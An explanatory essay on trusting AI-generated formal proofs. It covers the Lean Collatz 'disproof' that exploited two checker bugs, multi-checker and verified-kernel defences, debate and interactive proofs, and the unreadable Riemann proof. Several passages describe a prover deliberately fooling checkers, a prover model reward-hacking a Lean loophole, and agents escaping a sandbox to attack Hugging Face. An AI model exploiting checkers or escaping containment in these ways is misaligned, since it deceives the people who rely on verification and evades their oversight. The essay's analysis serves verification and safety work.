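The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he published on 25 July 2026. It passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. But the disproof was invalid, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. It exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

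Lean users can define new kinds of objects, including some that contain collections of objects of the same kind, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. For certain such definitions, the official kernel failed to check one part. The old version of nanoda checked that part but skipped a different check. The disproof filled the part that the official kernel didn't check with an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

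A bug like this is serious because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Suppose a system accepts both "2 is even" and "2 is not even". It must then accept "2 is even or the Collatz conjecture is false", because an "or" statement is true when either half is. But the system also accepts that 2 is not even, so it must accept that the conjecture is false. Kumar could have "proved" the conjecture in the same way.

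Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out about a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

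Kumar used the bug to publicize the launch of his company, according to the essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The company uses Candle, a checker he co-wrote that comes with a proof that it is correct. The essay adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

On Xena, Buzzard places the truth between two extreme reactions to news of this kind, that a paper with Lean code must be correct and that the bug shows Lean verification reveals very little. The details of the bug support him. It was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and could be reached only through special code that sends a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the ordinary front end that would have rejected it. The bug therefore gave people little reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians had written in the usual way, but good reason to doubt a proof from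 someone who wanted to deceive them.

Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson on 30 July. Lean stores full proofs for separate checkers, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and in July one of them, nanoda, had failed too. He compared the arrangement to driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either.

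Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and a mistake in those rules can let a contradiction through. Isabelle and a similar system, HOL Light, derive such definitions from a few basic principles. If a derivation contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too.

Two days later, de Moura reported evidence in favour of separate checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is close to the example Paulson lacked, although the mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's false theorem. A current copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof. The case for small kernels still holds, and de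 Moura writes that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler ones for Lean.

### What a second checker is worth

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will accept the same bad proof only one time in a million. But if one bad proof in 10,000 exploits a fault they share, both will accept it, so together they will miss at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Adding more checkers with the same fault would not bring the rate below one in 10,000.

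Different checkers can easily have the same fault. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, also had the July kernel bug because its code for handling those definitions was translated from the official kernel. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently, did not have the bug. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But even separately written programs can share a compiler, a type of processor or a misunderstanding of the rules, much as AI reviewers can share blind spots.

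The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that bad proofs arise at random. If they did, a proof would extremely rarely exploit unrelated faults in both checkers, but the Collatz disproof did not do so by chance. Lean's release notes (2026) acknowledge that someone can write a single proof to exploit a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in an external checker. Both checkers will then accept that proof every time, however few bad proofs they accept on average.

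If a prover can choose which proof to submit, whether each checker has a fault the prover can find matters more than how often the checker makes mistakes. Suppose each checker independently has a 20% chance of having such a fault. The prover then has a 20% chance of fooling a single checker, at most a 0.8% chance of fooling all three in a group of three, and at most a 0.032% chance of fooling all five in a group of five. The figures for groups are upper limits because one proof would have to exploit a fault in every checker.

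The 20% is made up, and a more capable prover would find more faults. If the chance were 90% for each checker, there would be up to a 59% chance that the prover could fool all five. Even with 36 independent checkers, the number Breitner counts in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, the chance would be up to 2%. Adding checkers therefore helps much less against a superintelligence, unless some of them have no faults.

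A formal proof is a fixed file, so people can check it again whenever someone repairs a checker or writes a new one. This gives them a lasting advantage over a dishonest prover, because a false proof has to pass every later check to stay undetected. Rechecking helps little, however, if people have already acted on the theorem in a way they cannot undo.

### A checker with a proof of its own

Testing cannot show that a checker has no faults. The Lean Kernel Arena has a test set of 140 proofs that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject. A checker that wrongly accepted 3% of bad proofs like these would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 97. A clever prover would also look for a fault that none of the tests covers.

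Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that only a proof can establish that a program has no exploitable fault, and that even a proof moves the risk elsewhere rather than removing it completely.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's development team, set out in the summer of 2026 to write a checker with such a proof. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify a copy of nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. After a few weeks the modified copy could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he eventually abandoned it.

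Con-leche, the checker that the volunteers later used on the Riemann hypothesis, has one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof gives each part of Lean a meaning in set theory. A statement corresponds to a set, a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set, and a contradiction corresponds to the empty set. Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts has a consistent meaning of this kind. Con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of a contradiction, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has none.

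This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and it doesn't slow the checker down. According to de Moura's figures, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib.

But the proof covers only con-leche's program as written in Lean. A compiler has to translate that program into instructions for a processor, and supporting code called the runtime manages memory and files while the program runs. Either can have faults. *Who watches the watchers*, on the blog kirancodes, describes how a Claude agent ran software verified in Lean 105 million times on test inputs. It found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which the software's proofs had assumed was correct.

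*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a mismatch that the security firm Trail of Bits found between Lean's logic and its compiled code. In one extreme case, a function that extracts part of a text gave an empty text by its logical definition, but its compiled version returned the whole original. These results contradict each other, and the contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an optional command that tells Lean to trust compiled code. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one for that command.

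To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's too, so people can check a proof with both versions and compare the answers. Lean now has a command that runs a proof through all the kernels that come with it. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory, rather than continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

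### What the circle of trust rests on

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so people's trust in con-leche depends on that kernel. Yet they wanted con-leche because the kernel had contained bugs.

Con-leche could not break this circle by checking a proof of its own soundness, because a program that accepted every proof would accept that one too. Yampolskiy makes the same objection to verifiers that check themselves, since an error could cause one to confirm its own correctness. Con-leche's approval would therefore be weak evidence that it was sound, though a rejection would show that something was wrong.

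The circle is less worrying than it looks, because an undiscovered bug in the official kernel would make the proof about con-leche wrong only if the proof exploited the bug. An honest author would be very unlikely to do that by accident if reaching the bug takes unusual code. But a dishonest author could do it deliberately, and Claude wrote con-leche, the proof about con-leche and most of the Riemann proof.

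Someone who takes that possibility seriously needs evidence that doesn't come from Claude. They could check the proof about con-leche with nanoda, so that trust in con-leche no longer depends on the official kernel alone. They could also do without con-leche, since nanoda accepted the Riemann proof too. Whichever kernels they use, people still have to read the formal statement, and the computers have to work properly. Others can repeat the reading and rerun the calculation on different computers. But every Lean kernel applies the same logic, so an inconsistency in that logic would affect them all.

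### Why consistency needs an outside assumption

A system of axioms is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs.

The argument uses a sentence about numbers, G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. But the system can carry out this reasoning itself and prove "if the system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

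An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that of its own consistency. A system's proof of its own consistency would therefore be no reason to trust it, even if Gödel's theorem allowed such a proof.

This is why the proof about con-leche has to assume that set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) identifies the set theory that matches Lean's logic in strength as the standard axioms plus an axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that if either system is consistent, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino prove that the two also agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts proofs of such statements in this set theory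 therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic.

For some theorems, people only need to know that a system is consistent to trust what it proves. Suppose a consistent system proves Fermat's Last Theorem. If the theorem were false, there would be positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The system could prove this equation by calculating both sides. It would then prove both that a solution exists and that none does, which a consistent system cannot do.

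Mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. This is a strong record, but a superintelligence might find one that people have missed. If it found a contradiction in the set theory that matches Lean, it could write a formal proof of any statement. Every kernel would accept the proof, even if none had a bug, so checking it with more kernels would not help.

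### Attacks hidden in a proof

Near the end of his paper, Yampolskiy asks whether someone could hack a verifier and hide the attack in the proof it is examining. The Collatz disproof shows that this is possible.

Some attacks also need the prover's code to run on the verifier's computer. Patrick Hulin found a bug that allowed such an attack with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could fool the kernel only if a malicious program ran in the same process. It did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs with comparator. But Lean's notes on a later release describe other bugs that remained dangerous when people used comparator to check an exported list of declarations without also using an external checker such as nanoda.

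Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made it look as if an agent had been sneaky. He is in a good position to know, but he might not have noticed an attack that succeeded.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports something close to a counterexample. A bug in older versions of Lean let one of its search commands report success when no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got through this way. DeepSeek had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. The paper concludes that provers trained like this "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

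This doesn't necessarily contradict Breitner, because the bug was outside the kernel and training can reward a trick that a model found by accident. But people would still be left with a false proof, and a system trained for long enough against a faulty checker could become very good at producing false proofs that the checker accepts.

AI agents have also attacked computer systems that nobody told them to attack. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment in July 2026. The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the exercises involved hacking, the case is weaker evidence about a system asked only to prove theorems.

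Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it on the community's forum take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. Both expect AI systems to find more bugs and some of those systems to cheat, but Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for a living, is betting that the experts would find the flaw in time.

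## Correct proofs that nobody understands

When several kernels have accepted a formal proof and experts have read its statement, people can be confident that the theorem is true but may still have no idea why. Mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed for almost fifty years about how much that matters, starting with a theorem about colouring maps.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that such a map could not contain any of them.

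In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and confirm it. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. The evidence for that part was that a machine had run a program and produced certain results, which is more like evidence from a laboratory experiment. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts his conclusion that accepting the theorem let an empirical element into mathematics.

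Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he starts writing that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. The other Martians admire him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a kind of proof. Tymoczko thought people who appeal to a computer argue as the Martians do, except that they have evidence that the computer is reliable. A superintelligence that announced its theorems without proofs would be in Simon's position.

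Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. In his view, an argument is a proof if every step is valid, whether or not anyone can survey it. Surveying it is one way to check the steps, and using a computer is another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that the empirical element was not new, since anyone who multiplies two long numbers on paper during a proof relies on their eyes, memory and arithmetic. In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that knowledge gained from a computer proof need not be empirical at all. He held that people may accept information from an apparently rational source without first collecting evidence that it is reliable, unless they have reason to doubt it.

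People do have reasons to doubt a superintelligence that might have its own goals, so Burge's argument would not entitle them to accept its claims. Teller's reply has held up best. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, which removed most remaining doubts without making the argument easier to survey. But the theorem also shows that a lack of understanding can last. A simpler proof from the 1990s still needs a computer to check 633 arrangements, and nobody has found a proof that a person could read through.

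### Reading the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Alpöge announced that the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but three days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge published none of those pages. He released roughly 175,000 files of Lean code, only one of which contained comments, according to Jay. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's reaction that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

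Mathematicians began writing explanations almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and sums it up in three steps. In simplified form they are:

1. A long arithmetic argument shows that, over certain long ranges of x, a weighted count of the primes up to x never exceeds its expected value by much more than √x.
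2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the count would break that limit. With a real part of 0.6, for example, the excess would repeatedly reach a size proportional to x^0.6. When x grows a millionfold, √x grows by a factor of 1,000, but x^0.6 grows by a factor of about 4,000.
3. The zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is ½. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, which step 2 rules out, so they all lie on the line.

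Number theorists know the methods behind the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which several of the new explanations leave unproved. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation and states that it does not derive the central arithmetic bound.

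*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presents the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose. It follows Sernau's much shorter proof, relies only on published results and never refers to the Lean code. The paper is more than 550 pages long and would take about a month to read at 20 pages a day. Mathematicians will still have to referee it, because the kernels checked the code, not Liu's text.

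Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What a proof is for

Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that the Lean code was a satisfactory proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share, because it lets them believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians do trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them could check a proof alone. They can't do that if no person can follow the argument.

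Anyone with a large enough computer can also check the Lean proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude. They still have to trust the computer and the kernel, but Detlefsen and Luker found the same kind of reliance in ordinary calculation. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument when they say that a proof should pass on ideas, because a successful run of the kernel doesn't pass on any.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he does not know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice can try to picture a third crossing, and the failed attempt convinces them. Lean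 automates the sceptic's objections, but a person who reads only its output never has the experience of trying an objection and seeing it fail.

By Friedman's standard, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use, because they rely on citations for most of them. Even if relying on a kernel is an appeal to authority, it also differs from relying on Simon, because people can test the kernel. They can read its rules, run the proof through a different checker and look up known bugs.

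The most hostile account is *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a response to OpenAI's October manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton were two of the three computer scientists who argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust theorems through a social process. They now write that "correctness is not comprehension", and that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not. In their view, a proof is useful because other people learn its techniques and apply them to different problems. They consider a proof useless if a graduate student can learn nothing from it, even if it has no errors.

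Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case is already out of date. They predicted that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", but in the same month, every kernel that finished checking the Riemann proof accepted it. They are also too quick to dismiss the value of knowing that a theorem is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton's reply to this kind of argument is that nobody systematically goes back and deletes the "if".

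Removing the assumption sometimes matters in practice. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions, and Alpöge's code proves the version that Miller's test needs. Programmers can now rely on the test without an unproved assumption, even if they don't understand why the hypothesis holds.

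Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His own career helps explain this. The referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything, so he led the project that produced a formal proof. Mathematicians can be unsure of their own arguments too. In 2020 Scholze asked others to verify one of his central theorems because he was not certain it was right, and a formalization project finished verifying it in 2022.

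These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who uses a theorem mostly needs it to be true, as Hales says, while a mathematician who wants to prove further theorems usually needs the ideas behind it. In a lecture that McBurnett discusses, Tao asks mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for "digestion", which includes explaining the result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof".

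### What people lose without understanding

A proof can be correct without explaining why its result is true. Suppose two players take turns removing one to three stones from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A computer could check every sequence of moves and correctly report that the second player can always win, but that result does not show who wins with 101 stones. People can work this out if they know that the second player wins by bringing each round's total to four. With 101 stones, the first player takes one and becomes the second player in the 100-stone game. If players may take up to four stones at a time, the same strategy works with rounds of five, so the second player still wins from 100.

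Repairing a proof takes the same kind of knowledge. Wiles could find a way around the flaw in his proof because he knew what each part was meant to do. If people rely on an unreadable proof and later have to drop one of its assumptions, they can ask the prover for a new proof, but they can't easily tell for themselves how much of the old one still holds.

However, people can sometimes extend a result even when its first version is unreadable. Nine days after Alpöge's release, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) adapted the method to functions attached to other number systems. The adaptation assumes three published theorems, and Lean has checked the deduction from them. DeMillo and Lipton's warning that such proofs freeze mathematics "in its tracks" therefore looks wrong. But if only AI systems can extend the work of other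 AI systems, people will no longer help decide which directions are worth pursuing.

Understanding a proof also helps people notice that it has answered the wrong question. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century of argument and counterexamples to settle which solids the theorem was about. They found the right definition by asking where the proof used the fact that a solid has no holes. Someone who knew only that a kernel had accepted the theorem could not have asked that.

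A second program cannot completely take over the job of checking that a formal statement matches the original question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that the program could compare the statement only with a formal version of the question, which a person would then have to judge.

People who understand one proof are also better prepared to judge the next. A referee who knows how a method works, like the one who opened a 70-page paper at page 37, can see where a new argument is likely to fail. Without that knowledge, people would need a complete formal proof of every new claim and would have little basis for judging a claim that lacked one.

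### Could a superintelligence explain its proof?

Yampolskiy argues that people will never understand some of a superintelligence's decisions. In Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, he defines incomprehensibility to mean that, for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. A superintelligence could still offer simpler explanations, but they would be less accurate. If a bank's AI system weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant and reports only the two most important, the applicant can follow the explanation, but the other 98 facts might have changed the result.

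One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that some decisions have no complete description shorter than the original, just as some strings can't be compressed. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same short form. Yampolskiy is right about this, but a mathematician doesn't need a complete description of how the system found its proof. Any valid proof of the theorem will do, and Sernau's rewrite could be far shorter than the original proof because it didn't have to preserve everything in it.

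Yampolskiy also treats explanations as proofs and applies Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. But the theorem doesn't rule out explaining a proof that a superintelligence has already produced. A better argument is that an explanation may be too long for a person to take in. Yampolskiy notes that anyone could rewrite a neural network as an enormous list of "if" statements, but says this would only make it "human-readable not human-understandable".

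People may be able to follow a long explanation if it is cut into small enough steps, as a formal proof already is, and they can use paper to make up for a short memory. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people and superintelligent machines belong to the same theoretical class of computer. But even at one minute for each of its 1,468,418 declarations, the Riemann proof would take one person about 24,500 hours, or twelve years of full-time work. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in about six weeks, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. Even a person who checked every line might not know why the proof takes the route it does.

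People understand long arguments by grouping the steps. Suppose an explanation has ten parts, each part has ten smaller parts, and so on. Six levels are enough for a million steps, and a reader can trace one step from the summary to the bottom by reading only 60 items. This works if each part states a claim that people can understand without reading everything beneath it. Liu's division of the Riemann proof into six parts suggests that such claims exist for that proof. Nobody has found enough of them for the four-colour theorem, and a superintelligence might prove theorems that have none.

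A superintelligence could also give an explanation that is easy to follow but misleading. People can test some of the explanation's claims with a kernel. In the illustrated guide to the Riemann proof, for instance, kernels separately confirmed that the hypothesis follows if the hard estimate is true. But no kernel can check a remark that a certain step is the key one, or that the method will not work on any other problem. Mathematicians would have to test such remarks by trying to use the proof themselves.

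## Questioning a stronger prover: interactive proofs and debate

A verifier that can ask the prover unpredictable questions can check many more claims than one that can only read a formal proof. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formally defined this kind of questioning as an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has only ordinary computing power but can make random choices, and it must reject a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does.

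### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling, which serves as a short certificate. But nobody knows a kind of certificate for showing that two graphs are different that stays short for every pair. Trying every relabelling is hopeless, since 100 points have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ of them.

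The verifier can test the claim by questioning the prover:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph the copy came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

Suppose each graph has six points, and the lines form a hexagon in one graph and two separate triangles in the other. A shuffled hexagon is still in one piece, so an honest prover can always tell which graph the verifier chose. Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. A shuffled copy is then equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

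A cleverer prover does no better at this, because the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss. As long as the toss stays secret, this check would work as well against a superintelligence as against a student, whereas most checks described so far get weaker as the prover gets better at finding their faults.

### Checking an enormous sum

Adi Shamir showed in a 1992 paper that a very large class of claims allows this kind of test. The problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class that includes long games against an opponent. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE. Shamir built on the sum-check method, from work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

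Suppose a formula has 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a prover claims to know the total of its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Nobody could add up that many numbers. A formula with two inputs shows how the verifier tests such a claim. Let f(x, y) = x + y + 2xy. Its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the total is 6. A cheating prover claims it is 8.

1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true answer is 4x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 6. The cheat has to send a formula whose values add up to 8, such as 4x + 2.
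2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. The cheat's formula gives 42, so the cheat must now defend the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 42. The true figure is 41.
3. The verifier asks for f(10, y) as a formula in y. The truth is 21y + 10. To get a total of 42, the cheat sends 22y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The cheat's formula gives 164, but f(10, 7) is 157, so the verifier rejects the claim.

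The cheat could escape only if a false formula agreed with the true one at the number the verifier picked. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, the cheat has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in each round. With 100 inputs there are 100 rounds, and the total chance is at most one in 10,000. The verifier can make this chance as small as it likes by picking from a larger range. Formulas with squares or higher powers give curves that can cross more often, which raises the chance slightly.

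We can write logical conditions as formulas of this kind. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. We can then write a formula that equals 1 for every route that meets the delivery firm's limit of 1,000 kilometres, and 0 for everything else. If no route meets the limit, the total is 0, and if any route does, the total is not 0. The verifier can therefore test a "no" answer even though nobody knows a short certificate for it. Shamir extended the method to claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every".

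The verifier does little computation, but even an honest prover has to compute the enormous sum. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that any AI system will have this kind of power. Under a standard assumption about physics, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that anyone could build, and computer scientists do not expect quantum computers to efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. The theorem therefore protects verifiers from provers stronger than any they are likely to meet, but a real superintelligence could not use it to convince a verifier of every true claim in PSPACE.

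A related theorem shows that, for any problem in NP, the prover can rewrite a written certificate in a longer, redundant form. If the claim is false, every certificate in this form has errors spread throughout it. The verifier can therefore check it by reading a few randomly chosen bits, as few as three at a time, provided the prover commits to the certificate before learning which bits will be read. Computer scientists call such a certificate a probabilistically checkable proof. If one three-bit reading misses a false claim 60% of the time, thirty independent readings, or 90 bits in total, would all miss it about once in 4.5 million attempts.

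### Where the guarantees stop

These methods need an exactly stated claim, random choices the prover cannot predict, and a verifier that follows the rules every time. In the graph test, a prover that could see the coin would pass every round. In the sum-check, the verifier may announce each random number, but only after the prover has sent the formula. A superintelligence that could predict or tamper with the verifier's random number generator could defeat both tests.

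Interactive proofs need an exact claim, which rules out most of what people would want to ask. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the theorem about reading a few bits both become false when the answer can depend on a "black box", meaning anything that answers questions but has no known formula, such as a person's judgement. The sum-check shows why this is a problem, because the verifier had to work out f(10, 7) although the original question was only about 0 and 1. A lawyer can judge whether a contract is fair with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but not whether it is fair when that value is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people can still verify claims of this kind if two provers compete.

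### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a competition in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

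One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge cannot count them, but can make Alice split the total:

1. Alice gives 95 primes up to 500, which is right, and 74 from 501 to 1,000.
2. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 73, and challenges that figure.
3. Alice splits the 74 into 37 from 501 to 750 and 37 from 751 to 1,000. Bob challenges the second figure, because the true one is 36.
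4. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number. About 100 splits would be enough for all the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. The judge doesn't need to toss coins in this game, because Bob knows where the lie is and can point to it.

The same idea covers all of PSPACE. Alice's moves correspond to "there is" and Bob's to "for every". If Alice's opening claim is true, she can answer every challenge, and if it is false, Bob has a challenge she cannot answer. A complete certificate for a ten-move win at chess would have to cover about 20 trillion lines of play, but two perfect players would show the judge only one. The judge learns who wins from that one line because each player would have chosen a better move if there were one. A false claim can win if Bob is too weak to find the refutation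 or has agreed to help Alice deceive the judge.

Irving and colleagues also consider a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. The judge may be able to assess that inference without knowing what its terms mean, just as anyone can see that if all blickets are wugs and this is a blicket, it is a wug. Alice cannot move her objection elsewhere, because by naming the first mistake she accepted everything before it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, since nobody knew whether people could judge well enough. Lean's kernel would be a better judge of formal arguments, so debate matters most for arguments that nobody can formalize.

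Human judges also make errors. Irving and colleagues mention belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and suggest using several judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of question they judge badly. How much a few errors matter depends on how the debaters learn. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that have to work out the truth from a series of verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead a good learner to make about k extra mistakes, plus a smaller amount. For debate, they construct problems where a learner makes only d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force at least some fixed fraction of d × k mistakes. If d is 20 and the judge errs ten times, the learner could make something like 200 mistakes.

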